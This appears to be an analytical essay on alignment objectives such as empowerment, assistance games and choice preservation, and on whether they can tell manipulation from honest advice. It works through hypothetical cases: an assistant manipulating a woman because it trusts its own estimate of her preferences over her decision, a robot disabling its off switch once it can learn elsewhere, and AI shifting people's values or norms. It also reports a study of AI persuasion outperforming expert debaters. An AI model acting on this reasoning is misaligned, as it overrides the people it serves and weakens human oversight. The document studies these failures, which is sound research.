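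But the same reasoning can justify manipulation. Suppose the employer will accept only the woman's signature, so the assistant can't act without her. It is 90% confident that the job is good for her and believes she makes the right choice 80% of the time. Leaving her free to decide is worth 7, while manipulating her into signing is worth 8. The assistant's only aim is to serve her preferences, and it manipulates her because it considers its estimate of them more reliable than her decision.

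The evidence also loses value if the AI can get it elsewhere. Suppose the assistant can predict from the woman's emails what she would freely choose, and its prediction matches her true interest 90% of the time. Acting on the prediction is worth 5, so even a perfectly reliable answer from her adds only 1. If the prediction is perfect, her answer adds nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the off switch is the only source of information in their model. If there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

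Perfect prediction doesn't give the assistant a motive to manipulate her. The assistant still serves her preferences, so it will drop the plan if it predicts that she would refuse. But it no longer has a reason to leave the decision to her.

Designers could try to keep an AI uncertain, but in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence warranted produced less value for the person. The loss grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from.

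Valuing information for its own sake would not help either. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* criticises Elon Musk's idea of making an AI safe by making it as curious as possible. Such an AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or learn enough about human flourishing and move on to something else. In the off-switch game, the robot protects the person's choice only because the information it gets from that choice helps it serve her.

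The evidence argument has a more basic limitation for Heitzig and Potham's AI, which is goal-agnostic and so has no estimate of the woman's goal that her decision could improve. Manipulated behaviour could still make its model of how people pursue their goals less accurate, but the AI could build that model from a sample of free choices and then need no more of them.

Assistance games and choice-preserving objectives overlap when the AI knows nothing about a person's preferences. According to Russell, an AI in an assistance game will then take "empowering" actions, which give the person more to choose from. As it learns what the person wants, it has less reason to keep the other options open. A goal-agnostic AI would keep protecting those options, but its reason not to manipulate anyone has to come from the way it measures choice.

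### Manipulation narrows what happens

Russell also describes algorithms with the opposite incentive, which social media platforms use to choose posts that maximise clicks. He argues that these algorithms learn to make people's clicks more predictable, as well as adapting to what people like. In Mitelut and colleagues' simulation, an AI that recommended the person's favourite option also eventually narrowed their choices to one. An AI that gains from a wide range of futures might seem to have a reason to avoid both effects.

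Whether the AI has such a reason depends on what the range of choices covers. Suppose an online shop sells a pair of shoes in red, green, black and blue, with a button for each colour. A shopper is equally likely to want any of the four, and if nobody interferes she buys the one she wants. If an AI talks her into blue 90% of the time, and she buys the colour she came for the other 10%, blue's share of purchases rises from 25% to 92.5% and each other colour's share falls to 2.5%. The entropy of her purchase drops from 2 bits to about 0.50.

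Her empowerment stays at 2 bits because all four buttons still work, and she could get any colour by pressing the right one. What she actually does makes no difference to her empowerment, as with the person who always leaves the lamp on. So plain empowerment doesn't penalise an AI for changing what people want.

An empowerment objective penalises manipulation that reduces what people can do later. If the AI persuades a shopper to spend her savings on shoes, she will have fewer options next month. An AI that maximised her empowerment over a long enough period would avoid that, just as it would avoid stealing the money. But the objective doesn't penalise the AI for manipulating her into choosing blue shoes over another colour if her later options stay the same.

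An objective could instead reward variety in what actually happens, but entropy has the same weakness here. An AI that picked a colour at random for each shopper and talked them into choosing it would keep the entropy at 2 bits. If the AI truthfully told shoppers that the other three dyes ran in the rain, nearly everyone might choose blue, which would lower the AI's score.

### Outcomes should follow what people wanted beforehand

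In a comment on Armstrong's post *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, Alex Turner, one of the researchers behind attainable utility preservation, imagined asking an AI for help with buying shoes. If he would end up with blue shoes whatever he had originally wanted, then the AI is probably manipulating him. The problem seems to be that his purchase has almost stopped depending on what he wanted. An AI that isn't manipulative would add to his knowledge and let him choose according to his preferences.

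Mutual information can express this idea if it is measured between the shopper's original wish and her purchase. The uncertainty about the purchase is 0.50 bits. Knowing her original wish leaves no uncertainty if she wanted blue, and about 0.47 bits if she wanted another colour, because she then buys blue 90% of the time and the colour she wanted 10% of the time. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.47 ≈ 0.35 bits, so the mutual information is 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15 bits, down from 2 bits.

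This is Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' goal revelation, with the goal fixed as the wish she had *before* the AI spoke to her. The timing matters because if the AI persuades her to want blue, she presses the blue button and gets blue shoes, so her purchase always matches her current wish.

Goal-attainment power falls under some forms of manipulation but not others. If the AI falsely tells the shopper that only blue is in stock, she may buy blue even when she wants red, which lowers her capability for red. If the lie works 90% of the time, her capabilities are 1 for blue and 0.1 for each of the other colors. At ζ = 2, and ignoring discounting, her power falls from 2 bits to log₂ 1.03 ≈ 0.04 bits.

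But suppose the AI gets her to stop wanting red. The recursion for capability keeps the same goal at every step, so it estimates how well she would do if she still wanted red. In that case she would still press the red button, so her capability for red would still be 1. Goal-attainment power therefore gives an AI a reason not to deceive people about how to get what they want, but it doesn't clearly give the AI a reason to avoid changing what they want.

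The table compares five things an AI could do in the shop. In the last row, the AI knows the shopper's wish before she presses anything.

| What the AI does | Entropy of purchase | Information from original wish to purchase | Empowerment | Shoppers who get the colour they came for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves shoppers alone | 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Talks them into blue 90% of the time | 0.50 | 0.15 | 2 | 32.5% |
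| Talks each shopper into a random colour | 2 | 0 | 2 | 25% |
| Talks everyone who wants red into green, green into black, black into blue, and blue into red | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| Predicts the colour each shopper wants and disables the other buttons | 2 | 2 | 0 | 100% |

The fourth row is a problem for Turner's test because purchases depend completely on what shoppers wanted, yet everyone leaves with the wrong shoes. Requiring the purchase to *match* the original wish could fix this, but it would also give a perfect score to the AI in the last row, which has made the choice for every shopper.

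In another comment on Armstrong's post, Adam Shimi suggested a way to capture what the last row leaves out. He thought attainable utility preservation would discourage an AI from changing what people want, because that would greatly change how well they could achieve it. But the AI could still manipulate people into getting what they already wanted, and many people would object to that too. He therefore proposed preserving "attainable choice", meaning that people's choices continue to come mainly from causes inside them and not from the AI. The AI could weigh this against attainable utility, and would still manipulate someone if that prevented a disaster. Shimi gave no formula, and it isn't obvious how to divide the causes of a choice into internal and external ones.

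Other readers questioned Turner's test itself. One pointed out that a shop assistant who tells a customer there are only blue shoes left may be telling the truth. Another noted that to apply the test, people have to imagine what they would have done with different preferences, and a skilled manipulator could interfere with their imagining too. Turner replied that he was offering a way to think about manipulation, and didn't claim it would hold up against an AI trying to get around it. A rule for training a powerful AI would have to hold up against such attempts.

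### Does freedom require unpredictability?

An AI that can infer the wishes behind people's purchases can probably also predict what they will buy. If a choice is free only when nobody can predict it, people would lose their freedom as soon as an AI understood them well enough to predict their choices, even if it never interfered.

Armstrong's post tests this idea on a real decision. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw satellite reports of five nuclear missiles heading for the Soviet Union. He disobeyed orders by not passing the warning on, and may have prevented a nuclear war. Armstrong considers six versions of the story:

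1. The events as they happened.
2. The events are still going on, and Petrov hasn't decided yet.
3. The events are over, but we don't know what he decided.
4. We know that Petrov would have decided differently if he had eaten eggs that morning instead of porridge.
5. Someone gave him the porridge on purpose, to bring about his decision.
6. A man with a gun forced him not to pass the warning on.

The first three versions differ only in timing and in what observers know, and it would be strange if Petrov's freedom depended on that. The fourth is more unsettling because it identifies a cause, but Petrov's situation is the same. The problems begin with what Armstrong calls manipulation, when someone chooses Petrov's porridge for him, and coercion, when someone holds him at gunpoint. Even at gunpoint, Petrov can either keep quiet or die, so simply counting his options would not reveal the problem.

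Empowerment gives a sensible answer in the first four versions. Petrov can either pass the warning on or not, which gives him 1 bit of control, however well anyone can predict him. Empowerment also reflects the threat of the gun if it is calculated far enough ahead, because one of his options leaves him dead. But it is also 1 bit in the porridge case, for the same reason that it didn't reflect the manipulation in the shoe shop.

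Requiring unpredictability would not solve this. Suppose the AI scored Petrov by the mutual information between what he actually does and what happens next, without taking the maximum over what he could do. If he were perfectly predictable, he would score 0 whether or not anyone had tampered with his breakfast. The AI could also raise his score by making him erratic.

One commenter disputed Armstrong's claim that knowledge doesn't turn an action into manipulation. If you give a child a gun that looks like a water gun but fires chemical rounds, you are responsible for the resulting deaths, even though the child freely pulls the trigger. The better you could foresee the deaths, the closer your act comes to murder. This objection is compatible with Armstrong's view of Petrov's freedom, because it concerns the person who serves the breakfast. A cook who knows what effect the porridge will have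 can be using it to control Petrov, even if serving the same porridge without that knowledge would be innocent.

An AI butler would usually be in the second position. It has to either serve Petrov something or let him go hungry, and it may know what each breakfast would lead him to decide. Armstrong proposes that the AI know about this influence but ignore it when choosing what to do. Steven Byrnes objects in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that an AI unconcerned with what people end up believing would be bad at explaining anything to them.

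Another proposal makes unpredictability part of the definition of agency. In 2022, the alignment researcher Abram Demski described "Vingean agency", which is present when an observer can predict the result of someone's behaviour more easily than the steps that lead to it. For example, when a person reaches for a cup of coffee, the exact movements of their hand are hard to predict, but they will very probably drink the coffee.

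Byrnes points out that this definition doesn't help against manipulation. If an AI brainwashed him into wanting as many paperclips as possible, and he then carried out a brilliant plan to make them, observers could predict the paperclips but not the plan. He would still have Vingean agency, even though the AI had given him his goal.

Vingean agency also depends on the observer. Byrnes considers whether this matters, since temperature is useful even though someone who could track every particle wouldn't need it. But he argues that the better an AI can model a person, the less sense it makes for the AI to think it is leaving a choice to them, because it can see what causes even their deepest wishes. An AI that protected people only as far as it found them unpredictable would protect them less as its model improved.

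The Petrov cases suggest that people can be predictable and still free. But the evidence argument depends on unpredictability. An AI that can predict someone's choices perfectly has nothing to learn by letting them choose, even though that person may be as free as anyone else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this in their own model, where the robot has less incentive to keep its off switch if the person will almost always press it.

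## Can the objective tell manipulation from good advice?

Suppose a man asks an AI how farmers keep pigs. The AI tells him the truth, and a month later he no longer wants to eat pork. An objective that penalises every change in what people want would penalise this answer, along with much of what teachers, doctors and friends do. If the objective ignores such changes, as plain empowerment does, the AI is free to talk people into wanting almost anything. To avoid both results, the objective has to distinguish manipulation from *counsel*, meaning influence that a person has good reason to welcome.

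Researchers who study AI persuasion define manipulation in several ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses concealment. It describes manipulation as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding, whereas rational persuasion uses honest arguments and leads people to beliefs they authentically endorse. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) counts influence as manipulation if it deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which is about robots that adapt to their users, focuses on whose interests the influence mainly serves.

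These definitions can disagree. If a care robot frightens a patient into taking pills that, on reflection, she would want to take, it bypasses her reasoning but serves her interests. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) handles such cases by asking first whether something is manipulation, then whether it is wrong. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that current frameworks do not yet reliably distinguish between helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation.

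### Manipulation and free will

Steven Byrnes suspects that manipulation has no exact definition. He works on motivation systems for AI loosely modelled on the human brain. One part of such a system would make the AI want people to feel good, which on its own might lead it to put everyone on a heroin drip. A second part would make it respect people's norms and preferences. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he worries that the first part would slowly undermine the second, because the AI could shift people's norms until they approved of the heroin. A precise definition of manipulation might help prevent this.

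Byrnes says that we ordinarily think a person wants a result when their movements are hard to predict but reliably lead to it. We also treat the wanting as having no cause, and if we find one, we seem less free. His example is ghrelin, a hormone released by an empty stomach. When he notices that ghrelin is causing his wish to eat, he can feel slightly like a puppet.

Manipulation is hard to define because people's wishes have causes, including biology, upbringing and what other people say. Suppose Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. We say Bob manipulated Ahmed because we trace the action back to Bob's will and stop there, as if it had no causes. But nothing in an accurate model of Ahmed would mark where his own will begins. Byrnes compares this to balancing a pile of rocks, where it makes no sense to ask whether you are letting the rocks express themselves.

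A mistaken picture can be harmless. An engineer can have the impression that the moon follows her as she walks at night and still plot lunar trajectories for NASA. But Byrnes finds the example worrying, because she plots them using a different and better model of the moon. An AI that planned with an accurate model of people would likewise not need the picture that gives "manipulation" its meaning.

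Whether people call influence "counsel" or "manipulation" also depends partly on whether they approve of it. Byrnes points out that bookshops sell *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, not a guide to manipulating people. An AI with a strong desire for some outcome could likewise classify all its influence as counsel.

### Comparing with what would have happened anyway

In 2024, the alignment researcher Max Harms proposed a stopgap, which compares a person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. The AI's score for empowering the person is multiplied by the similarity between the two, from 0 to 1. Say a woman has an 80% chance of putting her home city before her career if the AI does nothing, and a 50% chance after a long talk with it. One suggested measure, based on the information-theoretic distance between the two distributions, gives

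(0.8/0.5)^0.5 × (0.2/0.5)^0.5 = 0.8

so the AI loses a fifth of its score. It loses the same amount whether it lied to her or answered her questions honestly.

Harms acknowledged that this would discourage an AI even from discussing the history of philosophy. When Byrnes objected that plain facts can change what people want, Harms replied that the penalty applies only to changes in terminal values, meaning what people want for its own sake. As an example, Harms described taking a detour on his drive home after learning that an accident had closed the road. The news changed his plan but not his values. The rule permits an AI to tell someone that a shop is closed, but forbids it to tell them harrowing stories that change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes then conceded that he might have overstated his objection.

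This distinction allows a lot of ordinary information, but the AI has to identify which wishes are terminal. If the man who asked about pigs already cared about animal suffering, the answer changed only what he planned to eat. If he didn't, it may have changed his values, and the rule counts the answer against the AI even though he asked for it. A goal-agnostic AI would struggle to distinguish the two cases.

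The rule also fails when someone other than the AI manipulates the man. If a cult would have recruited him had the AI done nothing, then the cult's values are the baseline, and the rule penalizes the AI for protecting him.

### Ignoring the effect on the decision

Armstrong would have the AI ignore its known influence on people's decisions, but in *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* he doesn't define exactly what that means. The AI could score every action as if the probabilities of the person's decisions stayed fixed.

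Suppose an AI assistant scores 10 if a woman accepts a job and 4 if she declines. A balanced summary of the offer makes her 50% likely to accept, and a slanted one makes her 90% likely. An ordinary assistant calculates an expected score of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 for the balanced summary and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 for the slanted one, so it sends the slanted one. An indifferent assistant uses 50% in both calculations and gets 7 for each summary.

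This forbids influence that the AI chooses for its effect on her decision, and permits influence that is only a by-product. But the indifferent AI has no reason to prefer the balanced summary either. If the slanted one is a little shorter and the AI saves time by writing less, it will give her the slanted one.

Byrnes objects that an AI which doesn't care what people end up believing will explain things badly. The objection matters most for new and unintuitive ideas. He hopes AI will discover such ideas about AI safety and explain them to people. To do that, the AI has to notice where people are confused and work out how to help, which means planning to change their beliefs. Changing people's beliefs often changes what they want, too.

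A commenter on his post suggested a compromise in which the AI tries to help people fully understand the evidence and arguments, without steering them to a particular conclusion. This seems the most useful fix, because good teachers do something similar, but it still depends on the AI's judgement of when someone has understood. Another commenter pointed out that someone who sincerely believes a conspiracy theory is also trying to help others understand, and may not be able to tell that he is wrong.

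In a comment on Armstrong's post, a reader suggested that the AI disclose its influence instead. A butler who knows how breakfast will sway someone's decision could tell them, and they could then choose to resist. The reader accepted that this becomes harder when the AI is much more intelligent than the person.

### What someone would conclude in the end

Byrnes also considers using an ideal version of the person as the baseline, one who has had unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. Influence counts as counsel if it moves the person towards the conclusions her ideal version would reach, and as manipulation if it moves her away from them. This permits honest teaching and would normally allow the AI to keep her out of a cult.

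It also permits an AI to keep pressing her to take a job she has refused, if it predicts that she would accept after a thousand years of thought. There may be no correct prediction to make. Byrnes asks whether a person might go mad given unlimited time, and how many people would reach true beliefs by reflecting. He also leaves open whether the approach defines manipulation or is instead a way of having an AI work out human values.

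Another problem is that people's conclusions can depend on the order of their experiences. One commenter imagined an AI that could give someone a long list of experiences, some of which would make her care more about cats relative to dogs, and others less. If earlier experiences have more effect, the AI can control her final preference by choosing the order.

The commenter also described, with low confidence, a proposal from the Alignment Research Center. Each action the AI could take would lead to a future version of the person, and the AI takes an action only if these future selves, taken together, like it. For example, the AI might be able to show someone an advert so persuasive that she would want the world turned into paperclips. The future self who saw the advert would approve, but most of the others would be appalled, so the AI wouldn't show it.

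The proposal also deals with some versions of the cats and dogs problem. If each experience can push her equally far either way, and every possibility gets equal weight, her future selves' preferences average out to her current ones. But if one powerful experience moves her one unit towards cats, and none moves her towards dogs, then giving equal weight to "she has it eventually" and "she never has it" moves the average half a unit towards cats. If the experience is strange and complicated to arrange, it might get less weight. Someone has to choose the weights, which determine how far the AI may push her.

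### Leaving the decision to the person

An AI could instead change people only with their consent. Another commenter thought Byrnes had made the problem sound too hopeless, because people can agree in advance to be changed, as they do in therapy or life coaching. One reader wouldn't mind an AI making him enjoy salads more than burgers, as long as it asked first.

This rule can fail because people give consent before they know what will happen. As one reply pointed out, quite a few people agree to coaching or therapy and later feel that the coach or therapist manipulated them, and the same happens with cults. An AI could also manipulate the person before asking for consent, so the rule needs a separate way to tell whether the consent was free.

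Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, suggests that people tell the AI not to influence them in ways they would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases. This permits any influence that a person considers help. For example, one person could ask for blunt criticism and another could forbid it.

Another participant objected that an AI that wants a world full of pink ponies will search for ways to talk a person into wanting them without her considering it manipulation. Someone looking at the whole process from outside might still consider it severe manipulation. Herd replied that if an honest AI admits it is presenting ponies favourably, the person can tell it to stop, and if she is content, she probably does like ponies. He was assuming that the AI wants to follow her instructions and isn't looking for ways around them.

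The objector thought the AI could arrange for her never to ask the awkward question, or for someone less suspicious to ask it. The AI could also change its plans beforehand so that the honest answer sounded less alarming. Even if the AI followed her standard exactly, that standard could change over time. Byrnes fears that an AI could gradually change a culture's idea of what counts as manipulation without breaking the rule at any single step.

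### When the AI can change the scoring

In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues modeled changeable preferences formally by making a person's values part of the state of the world, so the AI's actions can change them. The AI then needs a rule for whether to use the person's values from before the change, after it, or at some other time.

For example, a woman might value learning the violin at 6 and an easy phone game at 1. After a few weeks of influence from an AI, she would value the game at 10. An AI that scores each activity by her values at the time she does it will change her values, because 10 is more than 6. An AI that always uses her original values won't push her toward the game, but if she later tires of the violin without any outside influence, it will keep steering her back to it.

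Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment for such cases. Each one either tended to allow influence that people wouldn't want or made the AI too averse to risk.

### Replies to Byrnes

Harms thought Byrnes had rejected too much of the everyday picture of human wanting. Engineers can already describe what a system controls for without assuming that its aims have no cause. A thermostat, for example, acts to reduce the difference between the actual temperature and the one on the dial. Human wanting is messier, but Harms argued that a similar idea could preserve much of the everyday picture. Byrnes answered that an exact concept can capture many of the associations of an incoherent one, and that it is pointless to ask whether the two are "really" the same.

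Harms's reply shows that wanting doesn't require an uncaused will, but it doesn't separate good advice from manipulation. If someone turns up the dial on the thermostat, it controls for the new temperature just as well as it did for the old one. We can't tell from this description whether that person should have turned it up.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment theorist, argued that an exact concept of manipulation probably exists, though he couldn't supply it. A general intelligence solves hard problems by dividing them into smaller ones and assigning these to different parts of itself. A part could often do better on its own small problem by taking over the others, but if parts regularly did so, the whole system could never solve anything complicated. So a powerful general intelligence must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating one another, and Wentworth guessed that different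 intelligences would arrive at a similar one.

Byrnes doubted that human minds have such parts. Someone who needs a wet jumper dry before going out doesn't usually ruin it in a very hot dryer, because they still have looking nice at the back of their mind while they think about drying it. The reply was that people often get absorbed in a small task and forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed, but said they later notice the mistake and learn from it.

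Even if Wentworth is right about minds, his argument needs another step before it applies to people. The parts of a mind serve a larger purpose, so we can judge by that purpose whether one part has wrongly changed another's goal. Nobody gave the man his taste for pork to serve a larger purpose, so we can't judge in the same way whether he was right to lose it.

Herd agreed with Byrnes that no definition can exactly separate manipulation from good advice, because people don't have settled long-term wishes for it to protect. But he thought human judgement could still tell the two apart well enough to give people a future they like a lot, if not the one they would most want. Whether Herd is right depends on how hard the AI is trying to get around people's judgement, which was also the point of disagreement about the ponies.

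An unnamed commenter defined deception without mentioning free will. Under this definition, an AI deceives a person if it tells her falsehoods or partial truths, these predictably give her false beliefs, and she acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the AI's preferences. This answers Byrnes on deception, because an AI with an excellent model of people can apply the definition as easily as anyone else, and probably more easily. The definition also covers Bob's lie about the button.

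But it leaves out manipulation that works without false beliefs. Another commenter noted that someone who starts out badly informed can become better informed and still be manipulated, if the AI chooses which of her mistakes to correct. An AI could also teach people only true facts about cats and dogs, but choose the order of those facts to determine which animal they come to love.

The last reply came from Jacob Cannell, who had argued that empowering people over the long run would serve most of what they value. Byrnes had read him as hoping that an AI would learn to avoid being manipulated itself and then apply the idea to people. Cannell said that this wasn't quite his view. He agreed that every approach to alignment is complicated by the fact that human wishes can change, and added that empowerment is not the same as the absence of manipulation. An AI that maximised people's empowerment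 might manipulate them because that was the best way to increase their long-term potential, much as parents sometimes do with children. Cannell thereby conceded the main point about choice-preserving objectives, which is that an AI could manipulate people in order to score well.

### How well AI systems already persuade

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) reports four preregistered experiments on how far current AI systems can change people's minds, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether the persuader was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

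Some of the human persuaders were elite debaters. All of these had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some returned after about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

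| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control (percentage points) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

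Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants seemed largely unable to tell when claims were inaccurate.

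These results make the proposed definitions harder to apply. Inaccurate claims that mislead people can count as deception, but many accurate claims delivered quickly can't, and an AI could describe them as rational persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that such long, fast messages may give people less chance to think of counterarguments, which comes closer to circumventing their capacity to reason. Participants' measured empowerment would change little in either case, because they could still hold any opinion or keep their money.

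The experiments tested AI systems instructed to persuade, not systems given a choice-preserving objective. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about matters with little at stake for them. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations. The researchers have not yet tested whether repeated conversations, which people who use an AI assistant every day have, sustain or compound the effect.

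## Does protecting future choices also protect safety and health?

Even if an objective that preserves choices can't rule out manipulation, it might still keep people safe and well. Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, bases this hope on instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to pursue the same means. People who want to raise a family, prove theorems or sail round the world all do better if they are alive, healthy and well informed, have enough money, and can get others to listen to them. An AI can help people get these things without knowing each person's goal.

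According to Cannell, a selfish AI would try to keep itself running, learn about the world, and gather resources and influence, whatever its final goal. He argues that an AI built to increase someone else's power would do the same things on that person's behalf. It would treat people as they would want to be treated if they were selfish or planned far enough ahead.

### How far ahead the AI has to look

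The argument holds only if the AI looks far ahead and discounts the future very little. An AI that discounts by 1% a day gives a disability that begins in a year only 2.6% of the weight of one that begins today, so it has little reason to mention a lump that will become dangerous next year. According to Cannell, as discounting approaches zero, the best plan for gaining power becomes the same as the best plan for whatever the person values. He claims this holds for a wide range of values, with exceptions such as a wish to die.

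Barely discounting the future causes a different problem. Suppose a woman can spend £100 on dinner or invest it at 5% a year, and twice the money buys twice the enjoyment. If next year's enjoyment counts for 96% as much as this year's, waiting a year is worth 1.05 × 0.96 = 1.008 times as much as eating now. The same calculation favours waiting every year, so she never has the dinner.

Charlie Steiner raised this objection in a comment on Cannell's post. He expected the AI to oppose people spending their power on anything and, if it could, to turn them into people who wanted power for its own sake. He compared people's values to rivers that run into the same ocean, where nobody can tell which river the water came from. Cannell agreed that a long view favours saving over spending, and suggested that designers could match the AI's discount rate to the person's. Another commenter doubted that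 anyone could choose the right time horizon. If it is too short, the AI neglects the future, and if it is too long, the AI never lets people spend their money.

### Death, illness, violence and poverty

Suppose a woman could reach any of 64 goals with certainty, which gives her a goal-attainment power of log₂ 64 = 6 bits. The table shows how various events would change her power at ζ = 2, ignoring discounting and goals already met. The goal counts are invented.

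| What happens to her | What she can still reach | Power in bits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| She loses the use of a hand | 48 goals | 5.58 | −0.42 |
| An illness makes every plan less likely to succeed | 64 goals, each with a 70% chance | 4.97 | −1.03 |
| She becomes too afraid of attack to go out alone | 32 goals | 5 | −1 |
| She loses her savings | 16 goals | 4 | −2 |
| She is in severe pain that doesn't affect what she can do | 64 goals | 6 | 0 |
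| A drug relieves the pain but makes her drowsy | 32 goals | 5 | −1 |
| She dies | One fixed outcome | 0 | −6 |

An AI with this objective has a reason to prevent most of these harms, even though nobody listed them. But each harm counts only if it affects her options. If she loses the use of a hand and then inherits enough money to open up 16 other goals, her options are back at 6 bits. If she is beaten and her injuries heal within a week, the beating counts only for what she couldn't do that week and for any fear that keeps her at home afterwards.

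Someone who is conscious but completely paralysed and unable to communicate can't change what happens, so they could score 0 bits on this scale, the same as someone who has died.

The AI also has to keep counting people after they die. To combine people's power, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* adds up a term for each person, and a lower total is better. In the simplest version, a person with *I* bits of power contributes 2^(−*I*). The woman contributes 1/64 while she has 6 bits. After she dies, she has 0 bits and contributes 1, so her death makes the total worse. But if the AI dropped her from the sum when she died, her contribution would fall to 0 and the total would improve. The paper avoids this by fixing the set of people in advance, but an AI in the real world would have to deal with births and deaths. The paper acknowledges that large-scale use would raise questions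 about population ethics and who counts as human.

How strongly the AI protects life also depends on how it treats risk. Suppose an operation would raise a patient's reachable goals from 32 to 64 (from 5 bits to 6) but might kill her, which counts as 0 bits. If the AI took a plain average of bits, it would favour the operation as long as the risk of death was below 1 in 6, because ⅚ × 6 = 5. The axioms in *A Fair Objective* permit this average, but the paper uses a more cautious rule. In its simplest form, the rule averages 1 divided by the number of reachable goals, and a lower average is better. This value is 1/32 without the operation, 1/64 if she survives it and 1 if she dies, so the highest acceptable risk falls to 1 in 63, or about 1.6%. The designer's choice of rule thus cuts the acceptable risk about tenfold, but both rules value being alive only for the options it gives her.

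Physical health could even become irrelevant. Cannell finds it plausible that an AI maximising human power would favour people moving their minds onto computers and a shrinking biological population. He isn't troubled by this, and sees it as continuing a trend in richer societies. But such an AI would treat the body only as a means to power, while some people value having one for its own sake.

### When relief reduces options

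The drug in the table relieves severe pain, but it lowers the AI's score by 1 bit and nothing offsets the loss. An AI that maximised this score would advise against the drug.

Pain usually affects what people can do by distracting and exhausting them, and goal-attainment power reflects this. If pain cuts the woman's chance of reaching each goal to 90%, her power is log₂(64 × 0.81) ≈ 5.70 bits, which is still more than the 5 bits she has with the drug. The drug would raise her power only if the pain cut her chances below about 71%.

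Adding "be free of pain" to the list of possible goals hardly fixes this, because the drug would then leave her with 33 reachable goals instead of 64. Splitting each goal into a painful and a painless version doesn't work either, because all goals count equally. Someone who can reach 64 goals has 6 bits, whether in agony or in comfort. A switch that turned the pain on and off would let her reach all 128 versions, giving her 7 bits, so the AI would have more reason to give her the switch than to cure her.

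A switch that turns pain on and off isn't a bad result for an adult who can use it, since she would presumably leave the pain off. The objective gives an AI a reason to keep painkillers available to people who can ask for them. It doesn't protect people who can't ask, or people whose pain relief would take away the few options they have left.

Much palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering in serious illness, also preserves options. A dying man whose pain is under control can talk to his family or sit in the garden. The two goals conflict if only deep sedation will relieve his pain. Suppose he can still choose between two ways to spend the afternoon, so he has 1 bit, and sedation would leave him with 0. His contribution to the sum over people would rise from ½ to 1, an increase 32 times as large as the one from the drowsy woman's lost bit. Heitzig and Potham chose this weighting so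 that an AI wouldn't take away one person's last binary choice to benefit another. But it also makes the AI most reluctant to relieve a dying patient's pain when he has little else left to gain. Whether the AI would resist if he asked for sedation himself is a separate question about paternalism.

Infants pose a different problem, because a newborn can't pursue any of the goals on an adult's list. Byrnes similarly said in a comment on Cannell's post that he had no idea how someone would spend $1 trillion to empower a pet turtle. The AI could instead count the power that a child will have as an adult. Power at age 18 keeps 83% of its weight with a discount of 1% a year, and 15% with a discount of 10%. Either way, the AI has a reason to vaccinate the child and send her to school. But it has a reason to comfort her when she cries only if this affects what she can do later, and almost no reason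 to comfort a baby who won't live long enough to make choices.

The weighting in the sum partly helps adults with severe cognitive disabilities. If a communication device raises someone from one reachable goal to two, the total improves 64 times as much as it would if someone else went from 64 to 128, so an AI would work hard to find such a device. But if nothing can widen the person's options, the score doesn't improve when they have company, familiar music or a comfortable bed.

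### Can learned values cover the rest?

Byrnes objected that people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves, so an AI that aimed only to increase their power would have different goals for them than they have for themselves. Cannell had traced status, curiosity and even fun back to a drive for power. Byrnes accepted that evolution may have given people these desires because acting on them tended to increase their power, but he argued that this doesn't mean people want these things as a means to power.

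Steiner added that strong optimisation might not preserve the listed benefits. Social status and intelligence do give people power, but he thought Cannell had found them by starting with things people already like and noticing that they give more power than their opposites. He compared this to an earlier proposal that an AI seeking surprisingly compressible data would make beautiful music. Music is compressible, but an AI that maximised compressibility would make something else. Likewise, an AI that maximised power might do so in ways that include little of what people like about health, status or knowledge.

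Cannell replied that an AI could use learned human values for the short term and power for the long term. He thought short-term wishes were much easier to model, which he said was why his post's title includes "almost". He accepted that some pleasures conflict with power, such as an expensive meal eaten alone at home. He thought a night out with friends was different because it mostly converts money into social influence.

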